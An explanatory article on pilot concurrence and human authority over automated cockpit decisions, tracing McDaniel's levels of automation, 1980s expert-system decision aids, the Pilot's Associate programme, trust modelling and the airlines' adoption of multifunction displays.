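# Pilot concurrence and human authority over automated cockpit decisions

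## What does it mean for a pilot to concur with a machine's decision?

Pilot concurrence means that a cockpit computer may propose an action but may not carry it out until a pilot agrees. It applies to decisions that need judgement, such as where to land after a failure, not to the small corrections an autopilot makes to keep an aircraft level. Designers argued for it in the 1980s, when few people trusted the decision-aiding systems then under development, and it is still part of cockpit design. Many sources call it consent.

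An invented case shows what is involved. A twin-engined airliner is far out over the sea when its right engine fails. The pilots shut the engine down and must now divert, that is, land somewhere other than their destination. On board is a decision aid, a program that assesses a situation and recommends or ranks courses of action. It compares three airports:

| Airport | Flying time on one engine | Weather | Runway | Aid's ranking |
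|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 minutes | Rain, gusting crosswind | 1,900 m | Third |
| B | 95 minutes | Cloud just above the landing limit, in a report 40 minutes old | 2,800 m | First |
| C | 130 minutes | Clear | 3,500 m | Second |

Crews seldom face this choice on real flights. Regulators call such flights extended operations, or ETOPS. CAAP's *ETOPS Certification* (2023), guidance from the civil aviation authority of the Philippines, applies the term to twin-engined jets and turboprops that fly more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport. The FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008), the US regulator's advice to airlines on such flights, sets a threshold above which an airline must investigate its engine failures. For an airline with approval for up to 120 minutes, the threshold is a fleet average of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. Even at that rate, a pilot flying twins would lose an engine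 about once in 10,000 flight hours, or perhaps twice in a long career. So neither pilots nor the people who build the decision aid can learn this choice by repetition.

### Four ways to use the same ranking

If the screen shows the table without its last column, the pilots have information and must weigh the options themselves. With the ranking added, they have a recommendation, but nothing in the aircraft has changed and someone still has to enter a route to B. McDaniel, in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, a paper from a US Air Force laboratory in the late 1980s, put both under the heading "operator aiding". The distinction is still worth keeping because the ranking, unlike the bare table, already contains a view about how many extra minutes on one engine a longer runway is worth.

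The system can also go further and prepare the route to B, ready to fly. The screen shows the new route beside a button, and the aircraft stays on its old course until a pilot presses the button. Pressing it is an act of concurrence, which is a pilot's explicit agreement, given before a machine's proposed action goes ahead. On McDaniel's scale of levels of automation, this arrangement is "consent automation", in which the function displays its pending action and then pauses indefinitely for a "GO".

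A small change in the software gives the pilot a veto instead. The screen shows that the aircraft will turn towards B in thirty seconds, and it turns unless a pilot cancels. McDaniel called this "optional consent", which is a little misleading, because a pilot who is busy with the failed engine and never looks at the screen has not consented to anything. The two arrangements produce different results only when the pilot does nothing, in which case the aircraft turns under a veto but carries on as before under concurrence.

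Requiring concurrence is not always the safer default. At 400 knots, every minute of waiting takes the aircraft nearly seven nautical miles further along a route that the crew may be about to abandon. If the pilots have passed out, waiting indefinitely is the worst arrangement. McDaniel covered that case with a separate rule that lets an automatic function take over from an incapacitated pilot only after it has queried the pilot and received no response.

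In an intermediate form, the aid might list all three airports, stop, and load whichever one the pilot selects. McDaniel gave this its own level because the pilot makes a choice and does not merely approve one. It still meets the definition of concurrence, because nothing happens until the pilot explicitly acts, but it demands a bit more of the pilot than a single button marked B. McDaniel based the level on how pilot and machine interact, so it is the same whether onboard artificial intelligence computes the options or the pilot typed them in before take-off.

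Concurrence and the veto both apply before the machine acts. An override is the pilot's power to stop, disconnect or overrule an automated function that is already acting. For example, the captain overrides the autopilot by disconnecting it and rolling level after the aircraft has begun its turn towards B. An override does not require the machine to announce its action or pause first, so designers could give pilots an override for every function without requiring their concurrence for any. McDaniel put override first among his sixteen rules, and he wanted it to take a single control action for critical functions.

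Authority, the broadest of these terms, means both the right and the practical power to decide what the aircraft does. A pilot can have the right without the power. McDaniel estimated that a pilot who watches an automated function continuously can intervene in about one second, while a pilot occupied with something else needs several, because he must first work out what has happened. If the machine in the veto example waits two seconds before acting, a pilot who is watching has real power to stop it and a pilot who is reading a checklist has almost none, although both have the same legal right.

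None of these definitions refers to what the pilot is thinking. A captain who presses the button out of habit has concurred just as much as one who first compares B's weather with the fuel on board. For the release of weapons, McDaniel used a stronger phrase, "informed consent", which implies that the pilot understands what he or she is approving. It takes experiments and accident records to find out whether pilots who agree have really checked the proposal.

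### Judgement and routine control

The decision aid shares the cockpit with two older kinds of automation. An autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold the heading, altitude or speed that the pilots have selected. A flight management system is a computer that stores the planned route, calculates position, time and fuel along it, and sends the autopilot steering commands to follow it. After the engine failure, the flight management system can calculate that B is 95 minutes away, and the autopilot can fly there once the crew have entered B as the destination, but neither system can determine whether B is the right place to go.

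When an autopilot holds 20,000 feet, its target is a single number, and an instrument measures how far the aircraft is from it. If the aircraft sinks by 40 feet, the correction is obvious and its effect shows within seconds. The pilot has nothing to weigh up, and a pilot who had to approve every movement of the elevator would do better to fly by hand. McDaniel classed the autopilot as "adjustable automation", meaning that the pilot monitors it and changes its settings without interrupting it. The pilot agrees to the altitude, and that agreement covers the thousands of corrections that follow.

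Choosing an airport, by contrast, requires judgement, which here means that no fixed rule settles the decision because goals conflict or because facts are missing or uncertain. Airport A keeps the time on one engine shortest but leaves the least room for a bad landing. Airport C leaves the most room but requires the longest time on one engine. Airport B depends on cloud that may have dropped since the last report and could drop further over the next hour and a half. No instrument converts minutes on one engine into metres of runway. To rank the airports, the aid must use some such conversion, but its designers chose it long before this flight. The pilots will learn whether they chose well only when they land, and then only about the airport they picked.

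Many people in aviation have held that pilots are at their best when a decision needs judgement. McDaniel, citing a 1987 NATO advisory report, wrote that pilots excel at assessing complex situations and at intuitive judgement. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, published in August 2025, similarly says that automated systems often fail in novel or ambiguous situations and that pilots are needed to balance conflicting goals. The association represents pilots, and its paper offers no figures for the claim. If a decision needs judgement, no calculation available to the machine is guaranteed to be right, but it doesn't follow that a pilot's judgement will be good.

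In practice the line between judgement and routine blurs, and in more than one place. Part of the diversion choice is plain arithmetic. Crews on long routes work with an equal-time point, which CAAP defines as the point on the route from which the flight time to each of two selected airports is equal, allowing for wind. If the airports lie a distance *D* apart along the route, and the aircraft would make a ground speed *g*₁ back to the one behind and *g*₂ on to the one ahead, then the point lies at a distance

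*x* = *D* · *g*₁ / (*g*₁ + *g*₂)

from the airport behind. With 1,200 nautical miles between the airports, a one-engine airspeed of 400 knots and a tailwind of 50 knots, *g*₁ is 350 and *g*₂ is 450, so *x* is 525 miles and either airport is 90 minutes away. In still air the point would lie at 600. A computer does this better than a tired captain, and nobody would call it judgement. But the definition begins with two *selected* airports, and the formula is no help in selecting them.

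Regulation also removes some of the choice. US airline rules in *Flight Operations*, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), require the captain of a twin-engine aircraft with a failed engine to land at the nearest suitable airport, "in point of time", where a safe landing is possible. In the example, this settles the matter in favour of A, and against the aid, only if A is suitable. The captain must still judge whether 1,900 metres of wet runway in a gusting crosswind is suitable for this aircraft on one engine.

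An aircraft with three or more engines leaves its captain more room. After the loss of one engine the captain may continue to another airport on a "reasonable decision" that doing so is as safe as landing at the nearest suitable one. The rule lists six matters to consider:

1. the nature of the malfunction and the trouble it might cause later
2. altitude, weight and usable fuel at the time of the shutdown
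3. weather on the way and at possible landing points
4. air traffic congestion
5. terrain
6. the pilot's familiarity with the airport

There is no formula for combining them, and a captain who chooses an airport other than the nearest must afterwards explain the choice in writing. Schiff's *Obligated to land* describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost one of its four engines shortly after leaving Los Angeles in February 2005. The captain consulted the airline's technical staff in England and chose to continue the 11-hour flight towards London. The US rule would not have allowed the captain of a twin-engine aircraft to make that choice.

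Even basic flying tasks can require judgement. Holding a speed is routine, but EASA's *General Considerations*, guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, allows the pilot in command to depart from the planned one-engine cruising speed after evaluating the actual situation. Similarly, the autopilot can hold 20,000 feet on two engines, but if one fails and the other can't keep the aircraft there, someone has to decide when to descend and how far. Whether the same function needs judgement therefore depends on the situation.

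### The pilot in command in law

The law gives final authority over a flight to one person, the pilot in command. The US rule is section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published in the eCFR as *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. Paragraph (a) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. Paragraph (b) allows the pilot to deviate from the rules of that part of the code in an emergency that requires immediate action, to the extent needed to meet it. Paragraph (c) requires the pilot to report such a deviation in writing if the regulator asks. The European Cockpit Association mistakenly attributes the emergency power to paragraph (a). The error matters because final authority applies on every flight, while permission to break rules applies only in emergencies. The eCFR's airline rules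 give captains a similar emergency power, which allows them to deviate from the requirement to land at the nearest suitable airport.

The international counterpart is Annex 2 to the convention on civil aviation, published as *Rules of the Air* (2024) by ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation. Annex 2 gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command" and makes that pilot responsible for flying by the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". These rules apply without exception over the high seas, where the airliner in the example has lost its engine. The phrase about the controls must have been written more with co-pilots than computers in mind, but it covers both, so a captain who lets the autopilot fly remains responsible for where the aircraft goes.

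These provisions make the pilot the final authority, but they don't require the pilot's concurrence before a machine acts. Final authority settles whose decision prevails in a disagreement. It doesn't settle the order in which things happen, and it allows a great deal of delegation. A US airline captain has full authority over the other crew members "without limitation", yet a co-pilot can fly a whole approach without the captain approving each turn in advance. As far as the wording of section 91.3 goes, the aid in the example could display its table, wait for a button press, or turn the aircraft after thirty seconds, and the pilot in command would be the final authority in every case.

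US airline rules require a dispatcher, the airline employee on the ground who follows the flight, to consult the pilot in command when an emergency in flight calls for the dispatcher's immediate decision. The dispatcher must advise the pilot, ascertain the pilot's decision and have it recorded, and may declare an emergency and act alone only if the pilot cannot be reached. This is very close to requiring the pilot's concurrence. Neither section 91.3 nor the articles of Annex 2 on the pilot in command impose a similar requirement on a machine, whatever regulators may now be asking of AI systems in particular. The airline rules restrict autopilot use by height. En route, nobody may use an autopilot below 500 feet above the terrain, or below twice the height that the aircraft would lose in an autopilot malfunction, if that is greater.

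McDaniel quoted section 91.3(a) and concluded that designers must regard automation as authority that the pilot in command delegates to a system, on condition that the system keeps performing acceptably. He inferred that the pilot can take this authority back at will, which is a power to override the system. He treated requiring the pilot's agreement beforehand as one of several levels of automation, to be chosen according to how reliable a function was and how much depended on it. His rules always required prior agreement only for firing weapons.

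## Why did low confidence in decision aids lead designers to require concurrence?

McDaniel wanted the level of automation to depend on how reliable a function was, and the decision aids of the 1980s had shown little reliability. Most of those under development were expert systems, programs that reason from rules taken from human specialists. Few had left the laboratory, and there was no accepted way to prove that one would work in flight. Requiring concurrence let designers put such a program in a cockpit without relying on it, because a bad proposal would change nothing unless the pilot accepted it. Low confidence explains much of the caution of the time, but for some decisions, officers and designers would have required the pilot's agreement even if the machine had always been right.

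### From rules to a recommendation

Martin (1986), in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, surveyed the field for the Air Force laboratory where McDaniel also worked. The programs he described hold their knowledge as rules of the form "if this and this, then that". Drawing such rules out of experts is slow work. For DENDRAL, a program that identifies chemical compounds, it took about 15 person-years of discussion with chemists. An invented rule for the diversion over the sea might read:

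*If* the runway is longer than 2,500 metres, *and* the cloud is above the landing limit, *and* the flight on one engine takes less than two hours, *then* the airport is suitable (0.7).

The number at the end indicates how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. In this example, an expert estimated it rather than calculating it from a count of landings.

Many expert systems, including MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, used backward chaining, which starts from a possible answer and works back to the facts:

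1. The program picks a few plausible answers, such as "B is suitable".
2. It finds the rules that end in that conclusion.
3. It checks each condition against its data, and looks for further rules where a condition is itself a conclusion.
4. It asks the user for any facts it lacks.
5. It ranks the answers by how well the facts support them.

Forward chaining starts from the facts and draws whatever conclusions the rules allow. Martin expected pilots and designers to prefer backward chaining. A forward-chaining program can seem erratic because its questions move from one possible solution to another. In MYCIN, which used backward chaining, a user could ask why the program needed a particular fact and see the rule behind the question.

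Uncertain data make the ranking less reliable than it looks. Suppose the aid treats the 40-minute-old cloud report at B as 60 per cent certain. One simple scheme multiplies that figure by the strength of the rule, giving 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 in favour of B. Both inputs are estimates, and a slightly different estimate for the cloud could put C first. Martin cited the Dreyfus brothers, a philosopher and an industrial engineer at Berkeley, among the sceptics. They thought computers had made no recent progress with uncertain data, and gave the example of a missile-warning system that had mistaken radar reflections from the rising moon for an attack.

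An expert system can also apply only the knowledge in its rules. If nobody wrote a rule about volcanic ash, the aid will rank an airport under an ash cloud as though the air were clear, with the same 0.42 beside it. This tendency to fail badly in cases the designers did not foresee is called brittleness. At a 1985 panel discussion, Randall Davis of MIT argued that expert systems deal with ideas that people do not completely understand, and that this would not change. Martin concluded from this that rule-based systems are certain to fail sometimes, because they will never contain all the knowledge they need.

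Adding the missing rule can create a new problem. Rules interact, and Martin warned that it is hard to work out which old rules need changing when a new one is added. The resulting contradictions may be very subtle and lead to a wrong decision only some of the time. Testers could easily miss such a fault, since the program may give the right answer in every case they try.

Brian Smith of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto told the same panel that engineers could check whether a program correctly implemented its designers' model of a problem, but had no tools for checking the model against the world. In the diversion example, they could confirm that the aid applied the 2,500-metre rule without error, but had no similar way to confirm that 2,500 was the right number. Verification was still a problem in 1991, when Edward Gliatti of the Air Force's Wright Laboratories reviewed a NATO symposium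 in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems*. He wrote that verification methods had to improve before anyone could prove that the technology worked and sell it to users.

### What the systems of 1986 could do

Martin tabulated a published catalogue of 179 expert systems by stage of development. Research prototypes made up 52.2 per cent and demonstration prototypes another 29.8 per cent. Only nine systems, or 5.0 per cent, were commercially available. Military science was the second-largest field after medicine. Martin cautioned that the catalogue could not include every system.

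These figures measure maturity, not accuracy, and a research prototype may give better advice than a commercial product. But most systems in the catalogue had never been in daily use, so designers had no record from which to estimate how often those systems would be wrong.

INTERNIST, an internal medicine program that covered about 500 diseases, correctly diagnosed 25 of 43 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The treating physicians correctly diagnosed 28, and the experts who wrote the journal papers 35. The three-case gap is too small to show that the treating physicians were better than the program, but the ten-case gap between the program and the experts is harder to attribute to chance. This larger gap fits Martin's expectation that an expert system will usually make worse decisions than the experts who helped build it.

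Low confidence in a machine is a good reason to ask a person only when the person tends to be right where the machine is wrong. The totals don't show whether this was true of INTERNIST and the treating physicians. INTERNIST was wrong in 18 cases, and the physicians, with 28 right answers, could have been right in all 18 of those cases or in as few as three. If they were right in all 18, a physician who had to approve each diagnosis could have stopped every error. If they were right in only three, the physician would usually have had no better answer.

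How easily people can repair a mistake also matters. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure the computers it sold. Over one three-month period, XCON processed more than 3,000 orders; more than 85 per cent of its configurations were flawless, and the rest were usable after simple corrections. Despite these errors, the program counted as one of the field's great commercial successes, and one estimate that Martin cited put the savings at about $18 million a year. But a crew that has flown for an hour and a half on one engine towards the wrong airport may have no simple way to correct the mistake.

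Martin noted that users had resisted some statistical diagnosis programs because they could not find out the reason for a program's question, even though the program might have performed excellently. He concluded that pilots would almost certainly not accept expert systems in the cockpit unless the systems could provide explanations on request. A pilot given only a button marked B has to trust the aid or redo all its work. If the screen also shows that the ranking of B rests on a 40-minute-old report, the pilot can ask for a newer one.

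Martin thought a program built by a team of experts might outperform any one of them and would give consistent answers under stress, when human thinking deteriorates. But he worried that people would apply the programs without questioning the assumptions behind the advice. He predicted that this would cause failures, and that the damage to the programs' credibility could stop further development. A pilot's check on each proposal would therefore have protected the technology as well as the aircraft.

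### Matching authority to reliability

McDaniel turned this kind of doubt into a design principle in a paper finished no earlier than 1 February 1988, the date of the newest source it cites. He argued that the level of automation should depend mainly on reliability and criticality. By reliability he meant that a machine is both working and doing its job as intended, and by criticality, how much the aircraft's survival and mission depend on the function. He thought the highest levels of automation suited functions that were very reliable and not very critical. Designers should not automate a critical function at all if it had neither a reliable backup nor redundancy, he argued, and they should assume that new equipment without a record would be less reliable than its makers predicted.

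Pilots had come to similar conclusions from experience. Cockpit computers required crews to enter more data, which led to more entry errors, and took other data from sensors that were not always accurate. McDaniel conceded that digital equipment was generally more reliable than what it replaced, but its failures were often total, and some faults lasted only a moment, so maintenance crews could not reproduce them. He wrote that pilots had learned to distrust these systems and check them constantly, and that they resisted fully automatic control of critical functions. He gave no survey to support this, but he cited the commander of the Tactical Air Command, who in 1988 called avionics reliability a major problem.

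Pilots had learned this lesson mostly from computers other than expert systems. McDaniel was writing about digital avionics in general, such as autopilots and a bomber's fuel-transfer system. Pilots of the late 1980s therefore had little experience with cockpit decision aids, and they distrusted them partly because of the reputation of older machines.

Low reliability did not by itself make concurrence necessary, because designers had other remedies, such as installing several computers and having them vote. McDaniel described the Space Shuttle, which pilots could not fly by hand because it was inherently unstable. Four primary flight-control computers ran at the same time, and the system ignored any computer whose result differed from the others. This worked as long as at least three computers remained, because if only two were left and they disagreed, the system could not tell which was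 right. A backup computer from a different contractor, with software by different programmers, guarded against a defect common to all four. Voting catches a computer that has broken down, but it would not catch a gap in an expert system's rules, since four copies of the same program would all recommend the airport under the ash cloud.

Designers could also let the machine act while the pilot watched. McDaniel doubted that this saved any work. Automatic terrain-following could fly a fighter fast and low, but the pilot still had to look out for towers and wires too small for the radar to detect, so he could not safely turn to another task. McDaniel also cited a review of 45 years of vigilance research, which had found that human monitors were not very reliable.

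Leaving the whole decision to the pilot was simplest, but the pilot would lose the aid's help. Concurrence kept that help and required the pilot's attention only when the aid made a proposal. McDaniel did not compare these options directly, but his points together explain why concurrence suited a decision aid of doubtful reliability, provided that the decision could wait a few seconds.

McDaniel admitted that nobody had yet gathered the data to show what level of automation was permissible at a given reliability. He thought that until someone did, it might be wiser to leave a function to the pilot than to automate it poorly.

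The practice of grading a machine's authority over decisions predates these arguments. McDaniel traced it to the levels of automation in T. B. Sheridan's 1979 article "Computer Control and Human Alienation". The Air Force Studies Board included Sheridan's levels in its 1982 guidelines for fighter aircraft. Judging by the article's title, Sheridan was concerned with more than faulty computers. His scale also came several years before Martin's survey, so distrust of mid-1980s expert systems cannot have produced it. That distrust could still have influenced which level designers chose, as McDaniel's principle suggests.

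### The Pilot's Associate

While Martin and McDaniel were writing, the US military was paying for a decision aid on a much larger scale. The Pilot's Associate was part of the Strategic Computing Program, on which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned to spend about $600 million over five years. Taylor and Reising (1995), in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, the proceedings of a workshop for aircrew, cockpit designers and AI specialists, date the start of the project to 1985. The Air Force's laboratories at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio directed it. Martin described four planned expert systems, two to assess and two to plan, with an interface through which the pilot could converse with them in ordinary language:

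| Expert system | Task |
|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Assess weather, terrain, targets and threats, and whether the aircraft's systems can meet the demands of the mission |
| System status | Identify failed or failing equipment and try to transfer its function to another system |
| Tactical planning | Recommend the best course of action in the present situation |
| Mission planning | Help the pilot maintain and revise the mission plan |

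Martin thought the project treated its expert systems as consultants. That fits the two planners, which were to recommend plans and help revise them. It fits the system-status program less well, because transferring a function from a failed system to a working one changes the aircraft. Zenyuh and three colleagues, who had worked on the project, described its purpose more boldly in a paper for the workshop whose proceedings Taylor and Reising edited. They wrote that it explored how artificial intelligence might help a pilot if it had the authority to rearrange displays, watch for the pilot's errors, propose plans and carry out almost any procedure on the pilot's behalf. Low confidence in decision aids did not stop DARPA from funding research on a machine with that much authority.

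*Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) briefly describes two ways of obtaining the pilot's agreement that the project tried. In one, the crew decided before take-off which tasks the automation would perform in each phase of the mission. In the other, the computer estimated the pilot's workload during the flight and proposed to take over some of the work, and the pilot could deny the proposal. The first method works like selecting an altitude on an autopilot. The second requires concurrence if the computer waits for the pilot's answer, but gives the pilot a veto if the computer proceeds unless the pilot objects.

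Zenyuh and his colleagues had interviewed pilots about what such a machine should be allowed to do. The pilots wanted it to follow their lead and never seize control, and they wanted to be able to override it at any time and switch off all or part of it. Everyone accepted these principles, but they were hard to program because many referred to conditions, such as high mental workload or stress, that the software could not detect directly. The builders considered giving the machine a psychological model of the pilot to work out the pilot's intentions and focus of attention, but they decided that such models were not effective because they depended on mental states the machine could not observe. The pilots said they would accept help more readily if it depended on visible features of the situation.

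The builders responded by replacing broad principles with specific authorisations, adding detail about the situation until each rule was precise enough for a computer to apply. In an invented example, "do not disturb a busy pilot" might become "show no new route while the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its wheels down". A pilot can agree to such a rule in advance because both pilot and machine can detect when it applies.

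The same team observed that experienced crews in two-seat fighters spoke to each other only about once every 10 to 15 seconds. They understood each other well enough to do a good deal without discussion. This counts against asking for agreement every time, since a machine that stopped for permission at every step would be a worse crew member than a person, even if its reliability justified that caution.

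Gliatti's 1991 evaluation for AGARD listed the Pilot's Associate among several pilot aids that existed only in laboratory simulations and lacked the real-time electronics needed in an aircraft. He thought designers would have to introduce such aids gradually to win pilots' confidence. At the 1994 workshop, Victor Riley and a co-author credited the Pilot's Associate project with producing a working associate for a single operator, but said no associate had yet been used enough to show whether operators would choose to rely on one. The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, with McDonnell Douglas as its main contractor, used some of the project's results and was pursuing the same goal for helicopters. Aircrew at the workshop told Taylor and Reising that they did not oppose an electronic crew member as long as it did not surprise them and they remained in charge.

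### When trust rises

If low confidence was the reason for concurrence, designers should have wanted to relax the requirement as confidence grew, and Raeth and Reising did. They argued that automation had to go beyond "mother may I" approaches, in which it asks the pilot for permission to proceed. In a fighter under attack, answering these requests adds to the pilot's work. They proposed that the machine predict how much the pilot trusted it at each moment and use that prediction to help determine how much work to take on.

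They built on experiments by Lee and Moray, whose findings Zenyuh and his colleagues summarised in the volume edited by Taylor and Reising. People's trust in an automated system rose gradually while it behaved predictably and dropped sharply after a fault. If the fault persisted, trust recovered much more slowly. Lee and Moray had fitted a model to their data in which trust depended on the size of faults and on what had happened one step earlier. Raeth and Reising made three changes to it:

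- They added the danger that the pilot faces in combat.
- They allowed the size of a fault to take any value from 0 to 100 per cent, where the earlier model had four fixed values.
- They replaced the single earlier step with a weighted average over several steps.

A weighted average of the last *n* values, from the oldest *x*₁ to the newest *x*ₙ, is

*H* = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

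where each *w* is the weight given to one value. Suppose that a decision aid has a 40 per cent fault and then works perfectly for three steps. With equal weights, *H* is still 10 per cent. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which favour recent events, it is only 4 per cent. The first set of weights describes a pilot who holds the fault against the machine for longer. In Raeth and Reising's model, the weighting depends on the type of pilot, and they compared its predictions for experienced and inexperienced pilots.

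Lee and Moray had found that anything earlier than one step back was only noise in their data. Raeth and Reising acknowledged this but used a longer history because they believed it was necessary to represent combat and different kinds of pilot. They also treated all faults as equally significant to keep the demonstration simple, so they left out criticality, which McDaniel had considered alongside reliability.

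A deeper problem is that the model predicts trust, which may be undeserved. Raeth and Reising listed three sources of error in decision aids: rules of thumb that give acceptable but imperfect advice, hardware failures, and mistakes in software or data. A pilot may notice a dead display at once but never notice a poor route. The pilot's trust would then stay high, and the machine would take on more work just when it needed checking. Pilots could be too trusting even when faults did show. In Riley's experiments, over a third of airline pilots kept using an automated aid while it was failing. McDaniel's principle avoids this problem, in theory, because it ties authority to the machine's measured performance rather than the pilot's opinion of it.

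### Motives that do not depend on reliability

We can test this explanation by imagining a decision aid that had proved completely reliable and asking which demands for the pilot's agreement would remain. The legal argument would still hold, but it cannot explain concurrence on its own, because the pilot's final authority does not require the machine to wait for agreement first.

For weapons, however, McDaniel required the pilot's consent before the aircraft fired, and he made no exception for reliable systems. Group Captain G. A. Miller of the Royal Air Force gave a political reason in his opening address to the workshop whose proceedings Taylor and Reising edited. Rules of engagement might require a pilot to identify a target by eye before attacking, partly because commanders did not fully trust the sensors, but the rules were also politicians' last means of controlling events on the battlefield.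 Miller therefore expected that trustworthy systems would make commanders more confident of success but would not be given much more freedom. He was content to let the machine decide alone on routine tasks where mistakes were tolerable.

Pilots also had a professional interest in keeping their authority. When US Air Force speakers described an electronic crew member in London and Swansea in 1987, people at both meetings asked whether the pilot would always be in charge and why anyone would need a pilot at all. At the 1994 workshop, aircrew said they did not want to become "tag along button pushers". One session summary in Taylor and Reising reported that operators did not want the machine to try to do better than the human decision-maker, and called the question of whether computers could do so hypothetical. Zenyuh and his colleagues suspected that pilots might never delegate as much to automation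 as to another person, however intelligent the automation became. If so, their reluctance did not depend on the machine's error rate.

Raeth and Reising insisted that "more than ego" required pilots to be in charge, since pilots bore the ultimate responsibility for the mission. McDaniel called it natural for pilots to want control of functions on which their lives depended. Both arguments are reasonable. A pilot who resists a decision aid may be protecting a job, a life or both, and the workshop statements don't show which. Whatever the motive, pilots' wish for control mattered in practice, because McDaniel treated their acceptance as a condition that any automation had to meet.

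Most of this evidence comes from Martin, McDaniel, Gliatti, Raeth and Reising, who all worked at Wright-Patterson and wrote mainly about combat aircraft. Low confidence gave them a reason to choose concurrence for ordinary decision aids, while the rule on weapons had a separate justification. Airliners carry no weapons, so the case for concurrence there depends more on how often the machine is wrong and whether the pilot would notice.

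## Were multifunction displays adopted with the same caution?

A multifunction display is a cockpit screen that can show different kinds of information, chosen by the pilot or the system. These screens reached airliners in the 1980s, while decision aids were still in the laboratory. Airlines hesitated over them too, though mainly because of cost. Designers guarded against a faulty screen by keeping another source of the same information, a safeguard that did not require the pilot's agreement. Makers of light aircraft were far less cautious.

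### What a shared screen hides

McDaniel used the F-4, an older American fighter, to explain what pilots would lose without dials. Each control and display in its cockpit had a single function. A pilot found each reading on one gauge, which was always on and in the same place. Even the switch handles served as displays, because their position showed how the pilot had set them. The number of knobs and dials was intimidating, and McDaniel expected future fighter cockpits to look much tidier.

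He thought the tidiness was deceptive. A few screens could not show everything at once, so the pilot might have to press several buttons and step through menus to find a reading or start a function. That takes longer than glancing at a gauge, and the pilot of a faster aircraft has less time to do it.

In the diversion over the sea, the left engine's oil pressure matters a great deal once the right engine has failed. With dials, either pilot may notice the needle sinking while looking for something else. If the screen is showing a map of the three airports, the oil pressure is on another page, and the pilots see it only if they select that page or the system raises an alarm.

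McDaniel's rules were meant to limit this. The pilot had to be able to find out the status of any function, either from a continuous display or on command. Systems were to show only information relevant to the present or a coming part of the mission, and to mark any reading whose accuracy was uncertain. But they were not to withhold information that the pilot wanted. These rules are in tension, because choosing what is relevant also means choosing what to hide. McDaniel counted a display that fused information from two older ones as automation, because it did some of the pilot's work. A screen that picks its own page goes further by automating a small judgement about what the pilot needs to know.

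A single failure can also remove more information when instruments share a screen. A broken oil gauge removes one reading, but a failed screen removes every reading on it, and a fault in the computer behind it may disable several screens. McDaniel's observation that digital equipment fails less often but more completely applies here.

### From a research aircraft to the airlines

Military aircraft had used electronic displays extensively since 1960, according to Lane Wallace's history of a research Boeing 737 (NASA, 2023). A NASA fact sheet (2000) dates the first hints of a shift to screens to the 1970s, when flight-worthy screens began to replace a few of the older instruments. Both dates can be right if the earlier screens were mostly added alongside the dials.

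The average airliner of the mid-1970s had more than 100 cockpit instruments and controls. In 1973 NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia began a programme to test screens, among other things, in a 737 airliner. The aircraft had a second cockpit in the cabin, behind the ordinary one. Research pilots flew from the rear cockpit using screens, while two safety pilots sat in front with a full set of conventional instruments and a view outside. The safety pilots could take over by pressing one of two buttons or operating a trim switch, and the rear controls had only half the power of those in front. NASA could therefore try an unproven display in flight with the safety pilots and their instruments as a backup.

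Each research pilot began with two five-by-seven-inch monochrome screens. One showed the aircraft's attitude, meaning how far its nose was pitched up or down and its wings were banked. The other showed a map of the planned route, with dashed lines marking where the aircraft would be in 30, 60 and 90 seconds if nobody touched the controls.

The trials exposed faults that a bench test might have missed. In one control mode, the pilot commanded a flight path and a symbol showed the path the aircraft was flying. The symbol moved only after the computer and the aircraft had responded, so pilots had to guess how large a correction to make and often swung back and forth across the intended path. Engineers first added a symbol for the commanded path and later removed the original one. The original symbol had been accurate, so comparing it with another instrument would not have revealed the problem.

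Boeing sent some of its best young engineers to work on the programme and planned to put screens in its new 767, but then changed its mind. NASA's history attributes this to weak demand from airlines and uncertainty about the screens' cost. Colour screens were still hard to read in bright sunlight, and people doubted that monochrome ones could keep so many symbols distinct. Any new equipment might also mean retraining pilots. Saudi Arabian Airlines had already ordered some Lockheed L-1011s with a map screen, but the screens proved unreliable, their manufacturer could not support them, and they were eventually removed.

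Airlines accepted flight management computers, which could guide the aircraft, before they accepted multifunction displays, which only informed the pilot. That order is hard to explain if their main worry was handing decisions to computers. The flight management computer that Lockheed certified for the L-1011 in 1977 saved about 3 per cent of the fuel, or 1.75 million gallons a year for a fleet of ten. The industry also considered these computers a smaller technical risk than the displays.

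Boeing reversed its decision in September 1978, very late in the design of the 767. By then, a cost study that Boeing showed its customers in mid-1978 had suggested that monochrome screens might cost less to own than electromechanical instruments, and colour screens only slightly more. Airline representatives had also flown on NASA's 737 while it demonstrated a new landing system, and had seen the screens used in real traffic. They asked for colour. Boeing agreed but kept monochrome as a fallback until December, when the avionics maker Collins unveiled a colour screen that Japanese television manufacturers had toughened for use in aircraft.

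The 757 and 767 each had six main screens: an attitude display and a map for each pilot, and two for the engines. Airlines wanted the attitude display to be little more than a copy of the old instrument. They left out the perspective drawing of the runway, although pilots at Langley had flown more accurately and with less mental effort when they used it. NASA's history attributes this resistance more to economic and safety concerns than to psychology. A radical display could complicate certification and require every pilot to retrain, and pilots who moved between very different cockpits might make more mistakes. *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit* (Lee, 1989) reported that most screens still imitated the old instruments, at least for basic flight information, and also gave the transfer of training as the reason.

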